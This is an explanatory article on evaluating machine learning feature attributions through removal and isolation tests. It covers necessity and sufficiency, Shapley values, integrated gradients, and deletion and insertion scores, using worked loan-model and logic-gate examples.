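# Testing Machine Learning Models by Removing or Isolating Their Most Important Features

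## What it means to test a model by removing features

Feature removal is a way to check explanations that identify which parts of an input mattered most to a machine learning model's output, such as certain words in a review, pixels in a photograph or columns in a loan application. A researcher overwrites those parts, runs the model again and sees whether the output changes. In a companion check, the researcher overwrites everything else and sees whether the output stays the same. Neither check needs access to the model's internals. The altered inputs often could not come from any real photograph, sentence or person, which makes the checks more powerful than they first appear but also harder to interpret.

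### Models, features and what the data leave open

A trained model is a function that takes a list of values x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns an output f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will default or a score for the label "dog". A feature is any part of the list that someone can change separately, such as a pixel, a word, or a table column.

Training selects the function from a large family of candidates by adjusting parameters until the outputs match the known answers in the training data. Developers then measure accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training. This measurement establishes how the model behaves, on average, on inputs that resemble the training data, but reveals much less about its behavior on other inputs.

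In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. They retrained image, medical and language models while varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The statistician Leo Breiman had earlier named the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts his worry that two statisticians could fit the same data and come away with different pictures of nature.

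One model may deny a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) point out in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Differences between models can also stay hidden. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes decision-making systems that behaved identically in their original setting, although attributions pointed to different features in each. When the setting changed, the systems' behaviour changed in different ways.

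### Four attribution methods

An attribution method scores each feature's contribution to one output, and sorting the scores ranks the features. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, but four are enough to convey the main ideas.

The simplest way to rank features by importance uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the derivative of the class score, which measures how fast the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Because the derivative only reflects very small changes, it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised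 the output.

Integrated gradients, the method they proposed instead, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for absence, such as an all-black image. It accumulates the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0, x gets the full credit of 1.

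Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in a model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time, starting from none. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed a version for model predictions called SHAP. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the method must simulate an absent feature, typically by averaging the output over values from the data.

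The last method replaces one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed the same for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

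These methods can disagree even when each is implemented correctly. Take f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Replacing one feature at a time gives full credit to both, because resetting either to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the first two methods on this function and call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". Disagreement also occurs beyond toy functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

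### Why a ranking needs a test

Attributions can't be checked against known correct answers. People can check the label "dog" by looking at the photograph, but no dataset records how much each pixel contributed to a particular network's output. When a ranking looks odd, the attribution method may be wrong, or the model may really depend on something odd. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to distinguish these two explanations from a third, an artifact of altering the data.

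*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Judging an explanation by eye conflates the two, though an explanation can have either one without the other.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. The study took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as this happens. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, did not change. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any learning. Integrated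 gradients gave a mixed result, since the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions was lost. Plain gradients passed the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures across other kinds of explanation. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

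Lenders have a legal reason to care about the difference. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that a US creditor that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons, and that the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually scored. The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty remains. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using a form of Shapley value to select the reasons. If the resulting ranking is plausible but wrong, the lender will give the applicant plausible but wrong reasons.

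### A loan model with four inputs

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. The model's inputs are annual income, the amount requested, the number of payments missed in the past year, and a collections flag, which the bank's software switches from 0 to 1 at the third missed payment. The model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.10 for an income below $40,000, 0.10 for a request above $9,000, and 0.50 for three or more missed payments. The bank refuses any applicant whose estimate is above 0.50.

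One applicant earns $30,000, asks to borrow $10,000 and has missed four payments. The model outputs 0.80, and the bank refuses the loan. An attribution method ranks missed payments as the most important feature.

The removal test replaces the values of the highest-ranked features and measures how the output changes. The model still expects four numbers, so the tester has to fill in a value for each removed feature, using a replacement rule. If the rule is to use a typical applicant's value, four missed payments become none, the output falls to 0.30, and the bank would now approve.

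The isolation test keeps the chosen feature and replaces all the others. The applicant still has four missed payments but now has a typical income of $50,000, a typical request of $8,000 and a flag of 0. The output is 0.60, so the refusal stands. Both results support the ranking. The removal test checks whether the missed payments were necessary for the refusal, and the isolation test checks whether they were sufficient.

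*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind removing features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. The paper also counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, so a ranking of features by importance and the test of that ranking may use nearly the same operation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a logistic regression on loan records from LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, one that credits only features the model uses and one that also credits features correlated with those. They then reset up to ten features to the average, in ranked order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the first ranking.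 But the log odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum, so the first version of the Shapley value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Resetting the feature changes the log odds by exactly that amount, so the test measured the same quantity that the first ranking had used to sort the features.

The same procedure is also used outside lending. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked positions in sales histories from most to least important and compared the effect with masking in random order. Across 30 series, masking in ranked order changed the forecast faster, though results varied widely between series.

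### Applicants who could not exist

In the invented example, both tests produced applicants who could not exist. The removal test produced someone with no missed payments and a collections flag, although the bank's software sets the flag only at the third missed payment. The isolation test produced someone with four missed payments and no flag. Both applicants are counterfactual inputs, meaning altered inputs that a test feeds to the model, and both are off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the training data. Most off-distribution inputs are less extreme. For example, a photograph with a grey square on it could exist, but a classifier's training data may not include one.

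Asking a model about a person the bank will never meet can be useful. Suppose the bank might have either of two models. The count model is the one above. The flag model is the same except that it adds 0.50 when the flag is 1 and ignores the number of missed payments.

| Applicant | Income | Request | Missed payments | Flag | Count model | Flag model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $30,000 | $10,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
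| Removal test | $30,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Isolation test | $50,000 | $8,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The two models agree on every applicant who can appear in the bank's records, so testing real applications, however many, can't show which model the bank has. Testing either impossible applicant can. The difference would matter in practice if the bank reprogrammed its software to set the flag at the second missed payment, because the flag model would then start refusing people whom the count model approves.

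The invented models follow explicit rules, so they work as intended even on odd combinations of inputs, but a neural network may not. Its score may drop because the evidence is gone or because the training data contained nothing like the altered input, an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against removal tests on images. The training data also don't determine how a network responds to such inputs. Two networks that differ only in their random seed might respond differently, so a test result applies only to the particular model tested.

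### Three questions

Much of the confusion about removal tests comes from treating one experiment as if it answered three different questions: whether the feature ranking is right about this model, what the model relies on, and what causes the outcome in the world.

Checking whether the ranking is right tests the attribution method. If a method ranks missed payments first for the flag model, the removal test counts against that ranking but doesn't show whether the model is good. Chen and colleagues give an example of such an error. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The version of the Shapley value that takes correlations between features into account still gave body mass index some of the credit. That is wrong as a description of the model, which never received body mass index as an input.

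A tester can investigate what the model relies on without ranking its features, by changing them singly and in groups. The findings do not carry over to other models, however accurate those models are. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) criticizes classical importance measures for estimating a feature's importance for one specified model and ignoring other models that fit the data equally well. In the bank example, the flag matters in one model but not in the other.

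A model can depend on a feature that does not cause the outcome. The flag model depends heavily on the flag, so a ranking that puts the flag first is correct, but clearing the flag in the bank's database would not help anyone repay a loan. Even missed payments may be a symptom of something else, such as losing a job, that also leads to default. If no column records job loss, the model's use of its four inputs cannot reveal this.

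Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew which genes caused the outcome. They took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. The Shapley version that spreads credit across correlated features recovered more of the 40 causal genes. The version that had done better on the loan data recovered fewer, because it gave no credit to causal genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

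## Stating the claim: necessary, sufficient, both or neither

In the loan example, the missed payments passed both the removal test and the isolation test. Many features pass one and fail the other, so a tester can't predict the results from a high rank alone. Before running a test, the tester has to name a set of features, an output, and the effect the set should have on that output.

The applicant's income shows why it matters whether the output is the estimated probability of default or the bank's decision. Changing income from $30,000 to the typical $50,000 lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.70, but the bank still refuses. If the applicant keeps the low income and everything else becomes typical, the estimate is 0.20 and the bank approves. A ranking of contributions to the estimate would correctly include income, but income was neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusal.

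### AND, OR and XOR

Three small models show how a feature can be necessary or sufficient without being both. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both start at 1. Removing a feature means replacing its value with 0.

| Model | Original (1, 1) | x₁ removed (0, 1) | x₂ removed (1, 0) | Both removed (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

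The AND model outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Removing either input changes the output, so each is necessary. Neither is sufficient, because keeping only one gives 0. The OR model outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so each input is sufficient and neither is necessary. The pair is necessary, however, since removing both inputs gives 0. The OR model is the simplest case of redundancy, in which several features each provide the same evidence.

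The XOR model outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Here the inputs start out equal, so the output is 0. Removing either input alone changes the output to 1, so each input is necessary for the original output. Removing both returns the output to 0, so the pair is not necessary. A tester who only removed the pair would wrongly conclude that the model ignores both inputs.

In trained networks, too, a feature can be sufficient by itself but not when other features are present. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, trained a network to label film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. They then replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words. Keeping only "even" was enough for a negative label, but replacing only "choose", which left "even" and five other words,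 turned the label positive.

### Four tests from two altered inputs

Removing the top k features produces the same input as isolating all the others. In the OR model, (0, 1) is the input with x₁ removed and also with x₂ isolated. The output stays at 1, which shows both that x₁ was not necessary and that x₂ was sufficient. When the output is a yes or a no and the replacement rule is fixed, a set is necessary exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. The two tests differ in what the tester asks and expects, so the same result can count against a claim that x₁ is necessary and in favor of a claim that x₂ is sufficient.

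In the table below, the bottom features are all those outside the top k.

| Test | What it supports if the output changes | What it supports if the output holds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove top | The top features were necessary | The top features were not necessary |
| Keep top | The top features were not sufficient | The top features were sufficient |
| Remove bottom | The output needed something outside the top k | The output could do without the bottom features |
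| Keep bottom | The bottom features were not sufficient | The bottom features could replace the top ones |

A failed test is evidence against a ranking only if the ranking was presented with the claim being tested. Suppose a method ranks x₁ first in the AND model. Removing x₁ changes the output, but so does keeping only x₁, because the output also depends on x₂. The ranking isn't wrong, since the two inputs matter equally and one of them had to come first.

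An unchanged output is also weak evidence if it would have stayed the same whichever features were removed. In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1 and ignores a third feature, x₃. The original input is (1, 1, 1) and the replacement value is 0. Every combination of kept and replaced features gives 0, so no feature is necessary and every set is sufficient, including the empty one. The tests therefore can't distinguish x₁, which the model uses, from x₃, which it doesn't. They propose repeating the test on other inputs near the original, because changing x₁ may alter the output for some of them, while changing x₃ never will.

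### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Many models output a number, so a tester also has to decide how much change is enough. A group at Johns Hopkins University, in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), defined both properties by distance. Write f_S(x) for the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others take values from a chosen reference distribution. Write f_∅(x) for the average output when every feature takes a reference value, and Sᶜ for the features outside S. For a tolerance ε, and measuring distance by the absolute difference:

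- S is sufficient if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε, so that keeping S leaves the output close to the original.
- S is necessary if |f_Sᶜ(x) − f_∅(x)| ≤ ε, so that removing S leaves the output close to what the model gives when it has none of the original features.

This version of necessity requires more than a change in the output. Removing the missed payments lowers the loan estimate to 0.30, whereas replacing every feature lowers it to 0.10, so the necessity distance is 0.20. Keeping only the missed payments gives 0.60 against an original 0.80, so the sufficiency distance is also 0.20. In any model that adds up separate contributions, as the loan model does, both distances equal the total contribution of the features outside S. They can differ only when features interact. For x₁ in the AND model, the necessity distance is 0 and the sufficiency distance is 1, and in the OR model the values swap.

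The group combined the two distances in a weighted average, with weight α on sufficiency and 1 − α on necessity, and searched for small sets of features that made the average low. They also proved that a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature under two conditions. The original output and the fully replaced output must be more than 2ε apart, and the sufficient set must stay sufficient when other features are added. If the two sets shared no features, keeping everything outside the necessary set would keep the whole sufficient set, so the output would be within ε of the original. The necessary set would be missing, so the same output would also be within ε of the fully replaced output. The original and fully replaced outputs would then be at most 2ε apart, which contradicts the first condition. The film review network doesn't meet the second condition, because "even"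 stopped being sufficient when other words were added.

The Johns Hopkins group studied a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, and the choice between sufficient and necessary sets changed which bleeds the explanation showed. The small sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them, because one bleed can be enough for a positive result. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might think the network had missed the other bleeds. In a sample of 20 scans, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods found small sufficient sets but no necessary ones. The group's own method found necessary sets, but it had searched for them directly.

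The group also tested a network that detects smiles, and found that the sufficient set was the mouth. When they removed the mouth and had a generative model fill the gap, the model used the dimples and eyes to draw another smile, and the network's prediction held. The necessary set included the dimples and eyes as well as the mouth. When the group removed all of these, half of the generated faces had no smile. The mouth was unnecessary only because the generative model could restore it from the rest of the face.

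### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

So far each claim has concerned one input. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined probabilities for cases where the answer varies or the tester is unsure of it. Let X be a possible cause and Y an outcome, each either true or false. Write Y_x for the outcome that would follow if someone set X to true, and Y_x′ for the outcome if someone set it to false. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities:

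- The probability of necessity is P(Y_x′ = false | X = true, Y = true). It applies to cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, and gives the chance that the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_x = true | X = false, Y = false). It applies to cases where neither occurred, and gives the chance that introducing the cause would have brought the outcome about.
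- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y_x = true, Y_x′ = false), the chance that the outcome would follow the cause both ways.

Epidemiologists use the first quantity to express the chance that an exposure caused a patient's disease, a question that also comes up in lawsuits. The definitions also fit the two tests of the loan model. The removal test starts from the refused applicant and removes the missed payments. The isolation test can start from a typical applicant, whom the bank would approve, and add four missed payments.

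Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, analyze an imaginary bank that checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. As a man with bad credit, she would have had a 0.9 chance of being checked and a 0.05 chance of being approved despite failing the check, so the probability that her gender was necessary for the rejection is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. As a woman with good credit, she would have had a 0.2 chance of being checked and a 0.9 chance of being approved after passing, so the probability that her credit was necessary is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both factors have a probability of sufficiency of 1. Her credit therefore has the higher probability of necessity, although there is an 80% chance that the bank never checked it. Theories of actual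 causation address this problem by trying to identify which possible cause produced the outcome in a particular case.

Watson and colleagues use the same two names for different quantities. They draw altered inputs z from a chosen distribution and let c(z) = 1 when z has the property of interest, such as a feature at its original value. For an outcome y:

- The probability of sufficiency is P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1), the share of inputs with the property that produce the outcome.
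- The probability of necessity is P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y), the share of inputs producing the outcome that have the property.

Sufficiency and necessity can be compared with precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier. If a classifier predicts the outcome whenever the property is present, sufficiency is its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right. Necessity is its recall, the share of actual positives that it identifies.

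Pearl's necessity concerns what happens when the cause is absent, so Watson and colleagues describe it as the extent to which the cause's absence is sufficient for the opposite outcome. Their own notion of necessity has no counterpart among Pearl's quantities. To see the difference in the small models, suppose that the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally likely, the property is x₁ = 1, and the outcome is the model's output for (1, 1).

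| Model | Pearl: necessity | Pearl: sufficiency | Watson: necessity | Watson: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the XOR model, changing x₁ always changes the output, so both of Pearl's probabilities are 1. But the value of x₁ alone gives no information about the output, so both of Watson's are 1/2. The necessity measures can differ even more for rare features. If x₁ equals 1 in only 1% of inputs to the OR model and x₂ equals 1 in half of them, Pearl's necessity for x₁ is still 1/2, while Watson's falls to about 0.02, because x₂ accounts for nearly all cases with an output of 1. Pearl's version suits an applicant who wants to know what would have reversed one decision, while Watson's suits an auditor who wants to know what share of decisions with the same outcome a factor covers.

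Watson and colleagues used their definitions to build a search procedure that lists the smallest sets of features whose sufficiency passes a threshold, then reports what share of the outcome those sets cover together. On credit and spam data, they compared the best set of each size from one to nine features with the same number of top features from SHAP, the Shapley method described earlier. Their sets had higher sufficiency at every size. This is expected of a procedure that searches for sufficiency, but it shows that the top k features in a SHAP ranking need not be the most sufficient set of k features.

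### What a Shapley value averages

Watson and colleagues point out that when a model's output is 0 or 1, its average output with a set of features kept is the probability that the set is sufficient for an output of 1. Each step in calculating a Shapley value therefore measures how much one feature adds to the sufficiency of those already present.

This average can hide the difference between the two claims. In the AND model, x₁ adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the OR model, it adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its value is again 1/2. The scores are the same even though x₁ is necessary but not sufficient in the AND model and sufficient but not necessary in the OR model. In the XOR model, x₁ adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins second, so its value is 0 even though removing it changes the output.

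The Johns Hopkins group found a closer link by treating a set S of features as one player and the remaining features as the other. If the payoff rises as the output gets closer to the original, the Shapley value of S is at least |f(x) − f_∅(x)| minus the average of the sufficiency and necessity distances. With two players, S joins either first, which is an isolation test, or last, which is a removal test in reverse. A set that does well on both tests must therefore have a high Shapley value.

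### Searching for changed inputs

Replacing a feature with a single value can miss a change in the decision that another value would produce. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) searched for values that change the decision instead of fixing them in advance. To measure necessity, they let the search alter only the feature in question and divided the number of different decision-changing examples it found by the number requested. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and let the search alter everything else. The sufficiency score is the share of requested examples found with all features free to change minus the share found with that feature fixed.

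One published example is a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both inputs at 1. x₁ ranks first because its weight is larger. But lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 on its own changes the output to 0, so a search for such changes finds both features necessary.

They applied the measures to 200 people from each of three income and credit datasets. The feature rankings came from SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. In the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced examples almost every time. Sufficiency was near 0 in both the German credit and income data. In the LendingClub data, the company's own loan grade dominated the rankings. Changing it alone was nearly always enough to find one example, but its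 sufficiency stayed below 20% with the main search method.

These low figures partly reflect how the measures work. The German data have 20 features, so the comparison was between one feature and 17. Asking for several different examples also lowers the necessity scores of features with few possible values. In the loan model from the previous section, only 0, 1 or 2 missed payments would reverse the refusal. If a tester asked for eight examples, the necessity of missed payments could not exceed 3/8, although the feature is plainly necessary. A weak search inflates sufficiency, because the score rises when the search fails. Mothilal and colleagues saw this in the LendingClub data, where one of their two search methods had difficulty finding several different examples.

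Ranking features by necessity can also give a different order from ranking them by sufficiency. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to match invented clients with financial advisers and name the three client details that mattered most. The researchers scored necessity by changing one detail, and sufficiency by keeping one detail and masking the rest. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

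### Scoring both questions together

The framework from Urbaniak and colleagues combines the two questions in one score. It needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under other conditions. Each draw selects some suspected causes to alter and some other variables to hold at their actual values. The program then runs the simulation twice with the same random noise, once with the suspected causes at their actual values and once with alternatives. If y* is the actual outcome, yˢ the outcome with the actual values and yⁿ the outcome with the alternatives, the score for that draw is

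|yⁿ − y*| − |yˢ − y*|

A high score means that the outcome stayed close to what happened when the cause was kept and moved away from it when the cause was changed. For yes-or-no outcomes, a draw counts only if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second. In Alice's case this gives 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, which reverses the earlier order. The reversal depends on half the draws holding fixed whether she had failed a credit check.

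The paper also simulates an epidemic among 100 people under two policies. Lockdown reduces transmission by 60%. Masks reduce it by 45% alone, but add only 10 percentage points during a lockdown. The outcome is the number of people infected after the epidemic's peak, and more than 24 counts as too high. Slowing an epidemic can raise this number because more people are still uninfected at the peak, so a high number does not mean that a policy did harm overall. The probability of exceeding 24 was 0.07 with neither policy, 0.84 with lockdown alone, 0.81 with masks alone and 0.76 with both. When both policies are in place, removing either one changes this probability only slightly, so a simple removal test can't separate them.

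The combined score did separate them, using 2,500 draws for each policy:

| Policy | Average distance when altered | Average distance when kept | Difference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 8.276 | 6.578 | 1.698 | 0.965 |
| Masks | 7.536 | 6.673 | 0.863 | 0.491 |

Most of the gap between lockdown and masks came from necessity. Altering lockdown moved the outcome 0.740 further than altering masks did, while the distances for keeping them differed by only 0.095. The final score multiplies the difference by the square of 0.754, the share of draws that included the policy. The framework's general definition multiplies by that share only once, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the share was the same for both policies. Lockdown also scored higher than masks in 18 of 20 other simulated epidemics.

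The authors expected lockdown to rank first because it reduces transmission more, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it against an independent answer. In the simulation, masks scored 1.497 when the effectiveness of lockdown could adjust to the altered policies, but −0.161 when it was held at its actual value.

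## Running the test and scoring it

A ranking makes claims about the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on. Testers usually check them together by removing features one after another and recording the output each time. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the unit to remove, such as a pixel or a patch, a word or a sentence.
2. Fix the output to watch, such as a class probability, a raw score or accuracy.
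3. Rank the units.
4. Replace them in ranked order, without restoring the earlier ones.
5. Record the output after each replacement.
6. Summarise the resulting curve in one number.
7. Compare that number with the results of control rankings.

### A score with four features

Suppose a model's score is 3a + 2b + c + 0d, all four inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The original score is 6, and the right ranking is a, b, c, d.

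| Order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Mean | Mean ÷ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| d, c, b, a | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Random, on average | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |

A low mean is evidence that the ranking is good, because it shows that the score fell early. Only one of the 24 possible orders gives 0.33, so an order picked at random has a 1 in 24 chance of matching it.

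Removing the features in reversed order also gives a series of isolation tests. Once d and c are gone, only a and b remain, and they still give 5 of the 6 points.

### The standard scores

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They overwrote regions of photographs with random values, from most to least relevant, and averaged the drop in the classifier's score:

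AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. A higher AOPC is better. For a single input, AOPC equals the original score minus the mean of the curve. In the example, it is 4 for the right order and 2 for the reversed order.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead measured the area under the curve. Let p(t) be the probability of the predicted class after removing the most important fraction t of the pixels. Let q(t) be its probability after restoring those pixels to an image in which every pixel has been replaced.

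- Deletion area = ∫₀¹ p(t) dt, where lower is better.
- Insertion area = ∫₀¹ q(t) dt, where higher is better.

In the example, starting from four zeros and restoring a, b, c and d in that order gives 0, 3, 5, 6, 6. This is the reversed-order curve read backwards, so the insertion area is also 0.67. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that this symmetry holds for any function when both tests use the same replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so the symmetry may not hold for their curves.

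*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two scores for text. Let j be the class the model predicts for the full text x, let m(x)ⱼ be the probability it gives that class, and let r be the words the explanation selects.

- Comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ, where higher is better.
- Sufficiency score = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ, where lower is better.

If the explanation of the four-feature score selects a and b, comprehensiveness is 6 − 1 = 5 and the sufficiency score is 6 − 5 = 1. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words made the model more confident.

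Both scores depend on how many words the explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues first set that number to the average length of the evidence that people had marked in each dataset. They also used a version that averages over several lengths:

1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ₌₀^|B| [m(x)ⱼ − m(x without rₖ)ⱼ]

Here B is a list of lengths, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). The set rₖ contains the top tokens up to the k-th length. The averaged sufficiency score keeps rₖ instead of removing it.

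The deletion and insertion areas are still standard in 2026. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports both areas and their difference, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the difference as its final score. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria, including AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Choosing the unit and the output

Samek and colleagues removed regions of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. Larger regions require fewer runs of the model, but they can't separate important pixels from unimportant neighbours. Average document length in the ERASER datasets ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens, so removing ten tokens would delete most of a typical document in one dataset and almost none of it in another. The averaged scores therefore use percentages. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) ran separate tests on moments in a video, areas of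 the picture, and both together.

The size of the units can also favour one score over another. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which its method built importance maps for 1,000 photographs. Sharper maps did better on deletion, while coarser, more spread-out maps did better on insertion. With a spread-out map, insertion restores secondary evidence early, which helps the model recognise the object. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tended to favour broader maps, so it did not rank methods by insertion alone.

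The tester must track the score of the same class throughout, even if another becomes the model's top prediction. The choice of scale also matters, because many classifiers compute log odds and then convert them to a probability. A fall in log odds from 6 to 4 lowers the probability by only 0.016, while a fall from 2 to 0 lowers it by 0.38. The probability curve can stay nearly flat even as the model loses much of its evidence for the class. Hama and colleagues show that when the log odds are a sum of separate contributions, the best order of features is the same on both scales, although the areas under the curves differ.

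Accuracy is a coarser measure, because it changes only when the model's top label changes. *Learn to Rank* tracks accuracy across its whole evaluation set while removing the most or least important regions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the language model's label flips. A good ranking makes flips more common during deletion, so a higher deletion area is better with this measure. Readers comparing published deletion areas need to check whether higher or lower is better.

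### Ranking by sign or by size

Some features lower the output. If the example becomes 3a + 2b + c − 4d, the original score is 2. Ranking by signed value gives a, b, c, d, while ranking by absolute value puts d first. Removing d raises the score from 2 to 6, so ranking by absolute value gets a worse deletion area, even though d has the largest single effect.

A tester can instead record the absolute change, so that a rise of 4 counts as much as a fall of 4. The prediction gap on important features, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare, uses the absolute change. But a rise and a fall can still cancel when removals accumulate. Removing d and then a takes the score from 2 to 6 to 3, so the distance from the original score shrinks from 4 to 1 even though removing a lowers the score by 3.

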